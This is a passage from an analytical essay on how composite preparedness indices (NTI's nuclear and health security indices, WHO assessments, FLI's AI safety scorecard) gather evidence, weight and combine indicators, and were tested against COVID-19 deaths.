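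The largest comparison so far is by Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*. They are all WHO staff, so they were studying their own organisation's tools. They found 108 cases, from 93 countries, where a country had completed both assessments in the same calendar year between 2016 and 2023. They then matched indicators that measured the same thing, which gave 1,445 pairs of scores, and converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

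On average, countries scored themselves 13 points higher than outside teams scored them. Both assessment tools now have five levels worth 20 points each, so the gap is about two-thirds of a level. It was largest, at more than 20 points, for early warning surveillance, emergency response and infection control in health care. Scores in the middle of the scale differed more than very low or very high ones.

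The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 8 in 2018–2020 and 6 in 2022–2023. Bishowkarma and colleagues attribute this to revisions that made the wording and scoring of the two tools more similar. The earliest self-assessments did not use five levels, so part of the original gap came from the form rather than the people who filled it in. In the latest period, 25 of the 28 matched indicators showed no significant difference, but there were only 22 pairs of assessments, too few to rule out moderate gaps on single indicators.

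These figures may also understate the problem. A country that completes both assessments in one year fills in its own form knowing that outside experts are about to arrive or have just left. Countries that never invite evaluators don't have this reason to be careful. *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020) provides some evidence of this effect. Most countries lowered their own scores between 2016 and 2017, as the outside evaluations spread. Tsai and Turbat suggest that governments were learning the evaluators' standards or feared being contradicted, though funding cuts could also have reduced real capacity.

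Tsai and Turbat mainly wanted to know whether less transparent governments exaggerate more. They compared self-assessments with outside evaluations for 74 countries and found the self-scores were 1 to 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale. They measured transparency by the civil liberties ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy. They expected free countries to have smaller gaps, because journalists and citizens can expose false claims.

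The simple comparison showed the reverse. With the 2016 self-assessments, free countries made up 30% of the group with large gaps but only 6% of the group with small ones. Tsai and Turbat then controlled for human development, which combines income, education and life expectancy. After that adjustment, civil liberties had no significant association with the gap, though the estimate was too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. Higher development roughly tripled the odds of a large gap. They think experts in developed countries interpret the standards differently from the visiting teams.

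The link with development is uncertain. In the larger WHO dataset, the average gap was 11 points in both high-income and low-income countries, and widest in lower-middle-income countries, at 17 points. Civil liberties are also an imprecise measure of transparency, since a country with a free press may still publish little about its laboratories. Neither study justifies assuming that authoritarian governments exaggerate more, or subtracting a fixed number of points from a self-assessment.

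If every country exaggerated its scores equally, their ranking would stay the same. But *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations* found correlations of only 0.51 to 0.79 between matched items in the two assessments, where 1 would mean that the scores moved exactly together, so countries could rank quite differently in each.

The outside teams differ from the self-assessors mainly in what they accept as proof. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that officials may consider it enough that a capacity exists, while outside evaluators apply global standards of evidence and want to know that it works. For example, a health ministry can truthfully report that it has a surveillance system, but an evaluator who talks to the people running it may learn that it misses outbreaks. Questionnaire writers can ask only about failures they have thought of, whereas an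 evaluator can follow up on a surprising answer.

Even so, a JEE starts with the country scoring itself. *Governing and Measuring Health Security* reports that several ministries usually take part. Experts from other countries, selected by WHO from a roster, then complete the common template. The result is closer to a checked self-report than to an independent investigation. The country's own scores may influence the visiting experts, and the outcome also depends on who is on the team. Because both measures are imperfect, the 13-point gap between them does not show how dishonest countries are. Deliberate manipulation certainly happens, but these studies cannot distinguish it from optimism or a different reading of the question.

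### FLI's survey of AI developers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses both public documents and companies' answers to a survey. It sent the survey to the nine companies on 20 April 2026 and gave the evidence to its reviewers on 3 June. Of the 35 questions, 16 concern whistleblowing policies. Others cover outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams and practices. FLI publishes the answers in full and highlights them in the reviewers' evidence sheets, so readers can see which evidence came from the companies themselves. Two questions ask about each outside tester's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company, because a tester who depends on a company for income may be reluctant to criticise it.

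Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied to FLI's survey. xAI, which had answered before, did not, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. The five that replied also took the first five places in the ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have raised the five companies' grades by filling gaps that counted against the others. The published results are not enough to distinguish these explanations. FLI could test the second by asking some of its reviewers to grade the companies without seeing the survey answers.

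Since FLI takes official statements as truthful, errors in the survey probably favour the companies that replied. The WHO comparisons also suggest errors in that direction, but health ministries and AI developers are too different to assume the gap would be the same size. FLI could easily adopt one of NTI's checks. Because FLI keeps its survey largely the same between editions, it can compare each answer with the company's previous one and ask about any contradiction.

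FLI's account of its method has no equivalent of data confirmation. The four steps it lists are choosing indicators, choosing companies, collecting evidence and grading, and none of them includes a review of the draft by the companies. A company can answer FLI's questions, but it has no formal chance to correct errors in the rest of the evidence before publication. FLI could send each company its evidence sheet without the grades, so that the company could correct facts but would have no grade to bargain over.

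Chinese companies raise a different problem, because they tend to publish less about their safety practices and work under rules that many reviewers do not know. FLI's background notes on China's rules are meant to keep reviewers from judging these companies by the norms of America and Europe, where companies rely more on voluntary policies and public documents. The notes can correct a bias, since a lack of published information is weaker evidence of poor safety practices where companies do not usually publish.

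They can also lead reviewers to credit a company for the laws that apply to it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no published safety framework, and FLI says that their ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment. Yet for safety frameworks, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D− and DeepSeek got an F, a difference that the national rules they share cannot explain. NTI also treats law as a sign of practice, but it scores the states that make the laws. A company's legal duty shows what it ought to be doing, so a scorer could print that duty beside the grade and give credit only for evidence that the company has complied.

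### A ladder of evidence for AI developers

A scorecard can show how good its evidence is by recording how each fact is known. The table lists six levels, from an unsupported claim to an independent audit.

| Step | Example | Who could show that it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsupported claim | An executive says in an interview that the company tests its models thoroughly | No one, because it is too vague |
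| 2. Specific claim | A survey answer says that a named group tested a model for two weeks | The group, or an employee |
| 3. Detailed publication | A report gives the model version, the test, the method and the result | Researchers who can repeat the test |
| 4. Claim with a legal penalty | A company states that it has followed its safety framework, and the law punishes false statements about this | A regulator or prosecutor |
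| 5. Outside confirmation | Testers publish their own findings without needing the company's approval | Other testers with similar access |
| 6. Independent audit | Auditors examine internal records and interview staff | A second auditor or a regulator |

The order is approximate. A detailed report on a test that anyone can repeat may be better evidence than a vague statement made under threat of a fine. The evidence needed also depends on the claim. The published text of a whistleblowing policy is enough to show that a company has one. But a company's own account of how it followed its safety framework when it released a model should earn partial credit at most, and full credit should require evidence from step five or six.

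Strengthening the evidence for a self-reported claim can take little effort. For example, when a company reports that an outside group had two weeks of access, the scorer can ask the group to confirm it. If a confidentiality agreement prevents the group from answering, the scorer can publish that too.

### Legal duties and audits

New laws have begun to move some company statements to the fourth step. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within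 15 days.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The act defines a large developer partly by annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The risk to a company's reputation and the documents a lawsuit could reveal may matter more than the fine.

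Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most advanced models, normally by the time they put it on the market. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. A company that gives the regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a very large company, that is a far stronger deterrent than California's penalty.

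Scorers cannot see much of this evidence. The reports to the AI Office and the internal risk summaries in California are confidential, so an outsider may know that a company must file a report without knowing what it contains. A filing should therefore not earn the same credit as a published document. SB 53 lets a developer black out trade secrets and security details in its published documents, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A scorecard could similarly treat an explained omission more leniently than an unexplained one.

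Independent audits would help most with facts that a company has good reason to keep secret. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. Its proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), describes four levels of assurance, rising from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. All four depend on access to information that companies do not publish.

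An auditor could examine how a company protects its model weights and publish a short conclusion without describing the defences. A scorer could then rate weight security without helping a thief or guessing from the company's size. The conclusion's reliability would depend on the auditor's access and independence, so the scorer would have to report who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the company could block publication. Until Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028, a scorer who finds no audit of weight security can write "not verified" and give no credit, regardless of the company's own claims.

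## Weighting and combining indicators into one score

Once researchers have settled the evidence, they have to combine each country's or company's many indicator scores into one. This requires judgements about what matters most, and some of those judgements are hard to spot in the arithmetic.

### From points to a score

Economist Impact calculated the 2023 nuclear index with four formulas:

- indicator score = points earned ÷ points available × 100
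- category score = the sum of each indicator score × its weight
- normalised score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score) × 100
- overall score = the sum of each category score × its weight

Australia came first in the theft ranking that year. In the category for quantities and sites, it got full marks on two indicators, the amount of material it holds and its sites and transport, which each carry 37.6% of the category's weight. On the third, the trend in its stock, which carries 24.8%, it earned three of the four points, or 75 out of 100. The category score is 37.6 + 37.6 + 18.6 = 93.8, which rounds to 94. Economist Impact then combined the five category scores using the 2023 weights.

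| Category | Australia's score | Weight (2023) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | 94 | 19% | 17.9 |
| Security and control measures | 89 | 27% | 24.0 |
| Global norms | 96 | 19% | 18.2 |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | 100 | 19% | 19.0 |
| Risk environment | 89 | 16% | 14.2 |
| **Overall** | | **100%** | **93** |

The results in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023) give Australia 95 for global norms instead of 96, but the total is 93 either way.

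Normalisation is the least clear of these steps. Economist Impact defines the minimum and maximum as the lowest and highest scores among the ranked countries, but in the Australian example it used 0 and 100, which left Australia's score of 94 unchanged. Countries' scores for quantities and sites ran from 14 for the United Kingdom to 94 for Australia. Stretching that range to fill the whole scale would have given the United Kingdom 0 and Australia 100.

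When a scale runs from the worst country to the best, each country's score depends on the others. If the best country has four hospital beds per 1,000 people and the worst has none, a country with three scores 75. If the best has twelve, the same country scores 25. For NTI's Africa index, according to NTI, Economist Enterprise normalised the data from earlier years across the 54 African countries instead of all 195. An African country's 2021 score can therefore differ between the Africa index and the global one even where the evidence is the same.

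Stretching the scale so that the top scorer gets full marks would be misleading for AI developers. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and a stretched scale would turn that D+ into full marks. FLI avoids this problem by giving its reviewers absolute standards for each grade.

### Four ways to set the weights

NTI publishes the nuclear index as a spreadsheet in which users can change the weights. The 2023 version came with four ready-made sets:

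- expert weights, the default, which NTI and Economist Impact chose after long discussions with a panel of nuclear security specialists;
- equal weights for the five categories, which NTI calls "neutral";
- equal weights for the 21 indicators, so that a category with more indicators counts for more;
- statistical weights, which a computer derives from the pattern of the scores.

How scores are weighted and combined matters most for a country with uneven scores. In 2023 the United Kingdom scored 14 for quantities and sites, because it has a large and growing stock of weapons-usable material. It scored far higher on security measures (96), global norms (94), domestic commitments (100) and the risk environment (74).

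| Weights | Quantities | Security | Norms | Domestic | Risk | UK score | UK rank out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 19% | 27% | 19% | 19% | 16% | 77.3 | joint 9th |
| Equal by category | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 75.6 | 10th |
| Equal by indicator | 14% | 33% | 19% | 14% | 19% | 80.3 | joint 7th |
| Statistical | 3% | 40% | 23% | 15% | 19% | 89.5 | 3rd |

These recalculations apply each set of weights to the published category scores. The last two rows are approximate because those two sets of weights would also change the weights inside each category.

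The experts' category weights are all close to 20%, so replacing them with equal weights moves no country by more than two places. A long debate among specialists about whether a category deserves 19% or 20% would therefore be a poor use of their time. The statistical weights, by contrast, move the United Kingdom up from joint ninth to third. They also move Norway down from sixth to tenth, because it has little material but scored only 61 for security measures.

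The statistical method, principal components analysis (PCA), finds the weighted combination of indicators that spreads the countries out as much as possible. Indicators that rise and fall together get large weights because they reinforce one another, while an indicator that follows its own pattern gets a small one.

Among the 22 countries, scores for security measures have a correlation of about 0.8 with scores for global norms, but only about 0.2 with scores for quantities and sites. Britain and the United States hold a great deal of material under strict rules, Switzerland holds little under strict rules, and South Africa holds little under weak ones. Because a country's holdings don't predict its other scores well, PCA cuts the weight of quantities and sites from 19% to 3%. Within that category, it gives no weight to the amount of material.

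That result makes sense as statistics but not as security policy, because the amount of plutonium in a country matters to a thief whether or not it correlates with treaty membership. NTI includes the PCA weights only for experts who want to explore how the index behaves. Economist Impact warns users not to treat the PCA weights as an alternative to the expert weights, or use them to understand scores and rankings, because they ignore each indicator's intrinsic significance. The method also assumes that the differences between countries are real, not measurement errors, and that the largest differences concern nuclear security. The second assumption is doubtful when the scores also rise with national income.

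PCA would be even less suitable for AI developers. Nine companies are too few to give stable correlations, and an indicator that every company fails, such as human uplift trials, would get no weight. The method might also give large weights to indicators that track how much a company publishes.

### Why the health index changed its weights

NTI weights its two indices differently. It kept expert weights in the nuclear index because they bring what Economist Impact calls a "real-world perspective" to a tool meant to guide policy. The GHS Index used expert weights in 2019 but dropped them in 2021. Its six categories now count equally, at 16.7% each, and the 2026 index for Africa uses the same rule.

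The main criticism of the 2019 weights came from the index's own makers after COVID-19. The experts had given health systems and the risk environment less weight than some other categories, but NTI concluded that both proved "tremendously important" in shaping how countries responded to the pandemic. It now argues that an index should weight all factors equally if nobody knows for certain which matter most.

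This was a reasonable correction, but one pandemic is limited evidence for a new set of weights. A different disease might have made laboratory safety or border controls look more important. If anything, COVID-19 supported giving health systems and the risk environment more weight than the rest. NTI chose equal weights, which did not require it to guess what the next outbreak would be like.

Equal weights still require someone to decide what counts as a category, so NTI's further claim that they involve no subjective judgement is only partly true. If NTI merged early detection and rapid response, each of the five resulting categories would count for 20%, and the merged pair would lose 13 percentage points of weight without anyone discussing how much it should count. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, the critique of the 2019 edition, objects more broadly that global indices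 hide assumptions about values. Equal weights can hide such assumptions just as expert weights can.

The nuclear index has had no comparable correction because no nuclear theft has tested the experts' weights. The difference between NTI's two policies may therefore reflect the available evidence more than the merits of either method. Since neither set of weights can be shown to be right, it is more useful to test whether a country's position changes under several reasonable sets. Australia comes first under all four sets in the table, so a reader can trust that result more than the United Kingdom's ninth place. A scorecard of AI developers could give each company a range of ranks instead of a single rank.

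### Weights hidden in the points

How much each question counts depends on the published weights, but also on how many points the question carries and how many other questions share its indicator. The following figures use the 2023 expert weights.

| Question in the theft ranking | Share of its indicator's points | Most it can add to the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an independent regulator? | 1 of 1 | 7.8 |
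| How well must operators protect material in transit? | 2 of 2 | 3.2 |
| How serious is the threat of domestic terrorism? | 8 of 20 | 1.6 |
| How serious is the threat of terrorism from neighbours? | 4 of 20 | 0.8 |
| Must nuclear facilities have cybersecurity protection? | 1 of 8 | 0.5 |
| Must staff report suspicious activities? | 1 of 11 | 0.4 |

The question about the regulator makes up a whole indicator, which has 41% of the weight of a category worth 19% of the total. Answering yes to it is therefore worth about 18 times as much as answering yes to the question about whether staff must report suspicious activities. A regulator may deserve that much weight, since it enforces many of the other rules. But the experts discussed the weights of categories and indicators, so they may not have considered this ratio.

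The two terrorism questions show a simpler kind of hidden weight. Economist Impact scores the domestic threat from 0 to 8 and the threat from neighbouring countries from 0 to 4. Since it adds the points before dividing, the domestic threat counts twice as much.

Mixing scales can badly distort how much a yes-or-no question counts. If an indicator has three questions worth up to 8 points each and a yes-or-no question worth 1 point, the yes-or-no question supplies only 4% of the available points. If the scorer rescales it so that a yes earns 8 points, it supplies 25%. Neither option is always correct, but the scorer should choose deliberately. The simplest safeguard is to convert every question to the same scale, then assign a visible weight to any question that should count for more.

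NTI's cap of six points on its nine voluntary commitments also changes how much each commitment adds to a country's overall score. The indicator contributes up to 4.2 points, so each of the first six commitments adds 0.7 points. Without the cap, each of the nine would add just under 0.5 points. Giving more credit for joining a few schemes suits an indicator where no one scheme is essential.

A cap could solve a problem with FLI's scorecard, where a company loses credit if it declines to endorse the superintelligence statement. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, including the statement and FLI's own survey. If any three of the five earned full marks, a company could skip the statement without losing credit, as long as it met three of the others.

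A heavily weighted category can also have little influence on a ranking. The category "domestic commitments and capacity" counts for 19% of the theft ranking, but 15 of the 22 countries scored 100 in it, so it didn't affect their order relative to one another. Russia and Pakistan received the same 19 points from it as Australia and Switzerland. A scorer who wants a category to affect the ranking has to check that its questions still separate those being scored.

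### When strengths should not make up for weaknesses

All the calculations so far use a weighted arithmetic mean, which allows full compensation, meaning that gains on one indicator can offset losses on another. The weights determine how large a gain is needed. Under NTI's weights, a country can offset a seven-point loss on security measures with a ten-point gain on global norms. The OECD and the Joint Research Centre warn in their handbook that people often intend weights to express importance, when an average uses them to set these trade-offs.

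The handbook illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries scored on four equally weighted indicators. The first scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the second scores 6 on everything. Both average 6, although life in the two countries would be very different. The handbook's main alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root of the product. The first country then gets 2.14, while the second still gets 6. With unequal weights, the scorer raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

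The United Kingdom and Italy tied for ninth place in 2023, but Italy's category scores ranged from 55 to 100, while the United Kingdom's ranged from 14 to 100. The rows below show the results of applying four rules to the published category scores, using the expert weights for both kinds of mean. They also include North Korea, which scored 0 for global norms, to show how the rules work at the bottom of the scale.

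| Rule | United Kingdom | Italy | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (NTI's method) | 77 | 77 | 18 |
| Geometric mean | 64 | 76 | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean, but at most 40 points above the worst category | 54 | 77 | 18 |
| Worst category only | 14 | 55 | 0 |

The geometric mean separates the two countries by 12 points. It also gives a government a larger gain for improving a low score. If the United Kingdom raised its score for quantities and sites from 14 to 24, its overall score would rise by 1.9 points under the arithmetic mean and by 6.9 under the geometric mean. Ten more points for its risk environment would add 1.6 points under the arithmetic mean and 1.3 under the geometric mean. The handbook counts it as an advantage of the geometric mean that countries have more reason to work on their weakest areas.

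But it handles zeros badly. North Korea would get 0 overall no matter how much it improved its security measures. A scorer could replace zeros with a small positive number, but the result depends heavily on which number. North Korea would get 11 if its 0 were replaced with 1, and 7 if it were replaced with 0.1. Rescaling each category to run from the worst country to the best would make this worse, because the worst country in each category would always get a zero.

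A ceiling tied to the worst category is easier to explain. The scorer calculates an ordinary average and then limits it to, say, 40 points above the lowest category score. Countries with balanced scores keep their average, and a country with a serious weakness can see which category is limiting its score. The size of the margin is arbitrary, and once a country reaches the ceiling, improving its stronger categories no longer raises its score. But a country with a zero in one category can score above zero, which is impossible under the geometric mean.

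Another method in the handbook compares countries in pairs, category by category, instead of averaging their scores, and treats the weights rather like votes. A huge lead in one category cannot offset defeats in several others. The method produces only a ranking, so readers cannot see how far apart two countries are. It also becomes laborious with many countries, because the number of possible rankings grows very quickly. Nine companies would be easy to handle.

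Whether a rule is fair depends on whether one strength can substitute for another. Strict guarding can partly make up for a large stock of plutonium, so an arithmetic mean is defensible for the United Kingdom. A geometric mean would penalise the country heavily for material it cannot get rid of quickly. A treaty signature is a much poorer substitute for guards. A scorer could let high scores offset low ones among similar questions within a category, and restrict this between categories.

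The same issue arises in scoring AI developers. Publishing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives it) is useful, but it does not make up for having no plan to keep control of a system that exceeds human abilities. An arithmetic mean lets a high score on the first offset a low score on the second.

### How FLI combines its reviewers' grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lets each reviewer choose how to weight the indicators within a domain, so one may treat a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities as decisive while another gives more weight to outside testing. FLI averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades. It keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

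Reviewers with discretion over the weights can mark down a whole domain when they learn that executives can override a company's safety group, whereas a fixed formula might take off a fraction of a point. But nobody outside the panel can reproduce a grade reached this way, and a company cannot work out which improvement would raise its own. FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose the weights and keeping the weights consistent.

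One way to reduce this tension is budget allocation, a method in the OECD's handbook in which each expert divides 100 points among the indicators. The handbook advises against using it for more than about 10 or 12 indicators at a time, and FLI's domains have between four and ten each. Reviewers could set their weights before seeing any company's evidence, and FLI could publish the weights without reviewers' names. Reviewers could still depart from their weights because of an unusual fact and explain why they did.

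FLI's method also weights indicators implicitly, because the six domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four in existential safety would count for 4.2% of the overall score and each of the ten in information sharing for 1.7%. FLI may well want this difference, since existential safety concerns the most extreme risks, but it results from how FLI grouped the indicators.

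Converting letter grades into numbers adds another hidden weight. Neighbouring grades usually differ by 0.3 or 0.4, but a D− is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0, so a reviewer's choice between a D− and an F affects the score about twice as much as a choice between a B and a B−. Even if all seven reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer changing a D− to an F would lower the company's overall score by 0.017, which is more than the 0.01 that separated Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud.

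### Recalculating the 2026 grades

The next table shows what would happen to FLI's ranking if strong domains could not fully offset weak ones. It converts each company's six published domain grades from letters to numbers and combines them in two ways.

| Company | FLI's published score | Arithmetic mean of the letters | Geometric mean of the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 |
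| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 |

Anthropic scored 2.3 for risk assessment, 2.7 for current harms, 2.7 for safety frameworks, 1.3 for existential safety, 3.0 for governance and 3.3 for information sharing. Its geometric mean, the sixth root of the product of these scores, is 2.45. The top three companies stay in the same order. The other six each have an F in existential safety, which counts as zero, so their overall scores are also zero. Meta's C− for its safety framework therefore no longer distinguishes it from Mistral, which failed five of the six domains.

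The zeros are partly an effect of rounding. Every company's published score is higher than the mean of its letter grades, which suggests that FLI rounds its averages down to the nearest letter. An F could then stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral's published score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 2. Its one D− must be less than 1.0, so its five Fs must add up to about one point.

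Rounding also reverses the order of two companies. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain and better in governance, yet Z.ai has the higher published score. Z.ai's unrounded average must be higher in at least one domain, but readers who see only the letters cannot tell which.

Under a geometric mean, the rounding is too small to change the order of the top three, but it makes a large difference to Meta's score. If the F for existential safety stands for an average of 0.1, and the other letters keep their standard values, Meta's geometric mean is 0.80. If the average was just under 0.7, the result is about 1.1. A scorer should not apply a geometric mean to rounded letters that include an F. Even with unrounded scores, the geometric mean would be very sensitive to small disagreements near the bottom of the scale.

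A ceiling would handle these grades better. If no company could score more than one grade point above its worst domain, Meta would fall from 1.32 to 1.00, a D instead of a D+. The five companies below it would keep their scores. Anthropic's D+ for existential safety would limit it to 2.30, which would cut its lead over OpenAI from 0.38 to 0.02 and give it a strong reason to improve in that domain. These results also depend on the rounding, because Anthropic's D+ could stand for an average of almost 1.7, and the ceiling would then not affect its score. FLI could remove the uncertainty by publishing the unrounded domain scores it uses to calculate the overall scores.

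## Checking the score against outcomes: health security indices and COVID-19

The makers of an index can rarely check their scores against the kind of event the scores are about, but COVID-19 gave the makers of the GHS Index that chance within months of the October 2019 edition. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* recounts that the United States ranked first in that edition with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand scored 54.0. The US government quoted its first place early in the pandemic, but the country then did worse than most rich countries, and New Zealand did better than almost all of them.

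A few striking cases prove little, because any ranking of 195 countries will be wrong about some of them. Economist Impact does not offer the score as a prediction, but if laboratories, plans and trained staff are worth paying for, countries with more of them should on average have fewer deaths. Researchers can test this by calculating the correlation between scores and deaths. A negative correlation means that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, and a positive one means that they tended to have more.

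### The first tests

Boyd, Wilson and Nelson made the first check in 2020, using deaths from before the pandemic. *The Global Health Security Index*, a later briefing by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, reports that each additional 10 points on the index was associated with a 4.8% lower share of national deaths from communicable diseases. This was a fairly easy test. Infections cause a smaller share of deaths wherever clean water, vaccines and doctors are common, so almost any measure of a country's development would pass it.

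Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, expected countries with high scores to detect their first case sooner and to have fewer deaths. Early in the pandemic, neither turned out to be true. Deaths per million people in the first half of 2020 had a correlation of 0.31 with the GHS Index and 0.37 with WHO's outside evaluation, the JEE, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. NTI's reliance on public documents cannot explain this result, because the scores of experts with inside access did no better.

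Other researchers got similar results. Abbey and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the index did not predict how well the OECD's mostly rich members responded. Aitken and colleagues reported in their paper's title that the index predicted the COVID-19 burden "but in the opposite direction". By 2022, most published attempts to relate the index to the scale of the epidemic had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

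The pattern also seemed to hold across continents. Patel and Sridhar (2021) reported 1,294 deaths per million people in Europe and fewer than 205 in Africa, where WHO considered only 15% of countries adequately prepared. They thought part of the difference was real and came from experience that the scores had missed. For example, Liberia had improved its community health care after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, and Sierra Leone adapted the targeted quarantines it had used against Ebola.

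WHO's own interim assessment in April 2021 found no correlation between JEE scores and COVID-19 outcomes in the 100 countries that had completed an evaluation. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed how the world had handled COVID-19, concluded that such measures needed a "fundamental reassessment".

### Why the recorded deaths misled

A country can record a COVID-19 death only if someone tests the patient, identifies the cause and reports it. The GHS Index gives points for these abilities, so countries with high scores should miss fewer deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas et al., 2024) compared the deaths that countries reported in 2020 and 2021 with estimates of the true number. High-income countries had recorded 74.6% of their COVID-19 deaths, while countries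 in sub-Saharan Africa had recorded 8.8%. Among countries with the same income, a 10% higher score (55 instead of 50, for example) was associated with a death count about 11% more complete.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a correlation. The four countries below have the same population, and the best-prepared country has the fewest actual deaths.

| Country | Score | Real deaths per million | Share recorded | Recorded deaths per million |
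|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| B | 60 | 1,600 | 50% | 800 |
| C | 40 | 1,500 | 40% | 600 |
| D | 20 | 2,400 | 10% | 240 |

The scores have a correlation of −0.91 with real deaths but +0.97 with recorded deaths. A researcher who had only the recorded deaths would conclude that preparedness was useless or even harmful, although country D lost more than twice as many people as country A.

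Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be normal. This measure includes deaths from undiagnosed COVID-19. But many poor countries do not register all deaths, so researchers have to estimate the missing figures with statistical models.

Age also distorts the comparison, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. One correction is the comparative mortality ratio, which divides a country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each of its age groups had died at the same rate as in a reference country:

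comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over all age groups of (reference death rate × number of people)

Suppose that in the reference country COVID-19 killed 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else. At those rates, an old country of one million people, 200,000 of them over 65, would have 2,000 + 400 = 2,400 expected deaths. A young country of the same size with 40,000 people over 65 would have 400 + 480 = 880. If the old country had 1,800 excess deaths and the young one 1,320, their ratios of excess to expected deaths would be 0.75 and 1.5. The old country would have more excess deaths, but half as many relative to the number expected for its age structure.

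Ledesma and colleagues applied the two corrections one after the other in their 2024 study. The table shows how death rates 300 days into each country's epidemic, before most people could get a vaccine, differed between countries whose scores were 10% apart. All the figures are adjusted for income.

| Deaths counted | With a GHS Index score 10% higher | With a JEE score 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
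| Reported deaths | 9% more | 6% more |
| Estimated total deaths | 1% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 10% fewer | 15% fewer |

The direction changes step by step, as expected if under-reporting and age had each hidden part of the relationship. Only the last row is strong evidence of any relationship, and for the GHS Index even that result is of borderline statistical significance.

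The result also depended on the date of the test. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look*, followed 20 countries: the United Kingdom and the larger members of the European Union. He chose neighbours with similar age structures and fairly reliable data, so the other two distortions should have been small. The correlation between scores and reported deaths per person was +0.52 in July 2020. It had disappeared by the end of that year, then reached −0.55 by July 2021 and −0.71 by the end of 2021.

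The scores had not changed, but the virus had reached more places. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. Vietnam, which early commentators had praised as a success despite its score of 49.1, mostly had fewer than ten new cases a day until April 2021 but more than 13,000 a day by September. A test of the scores in mid-2020 therefore partly measured where the virus had arrived first.

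Finally, the result depends on which outcome researchers measure. Durmuş (2022), in *Does the Public Health Security Capacity Provide Better Preparedness for Health Emergencies?*, studied 180 countries and found that higher scores were associated with more tests, more vaccinations and a lower case fatality rate, the share of confirmed cases that end in death. That rate favours high scorers because countries that test widely find more mild cases, which lowers the rate even if the same number of people die. Recorded deaths per person are biased the other way, making well-equipped countries look worse than they are.

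### Tests with corrected deaths

Correcting for under-reporting and age did not immediately settle whether higher scores went with better outcomes. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They used estimates that allow for uncounted infections and deaths, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington. They also measured separately how many people caught the virus and what share of them died, which a simple death rate combines.

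Before testing the scores, Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for conditions that governments mostly cannot change quickly. These included season, altitude, population density and income for infections, and age, income, body weight and air pollution for the share of infected people who died. Age alone explained 47% of the differences between countries in that share.

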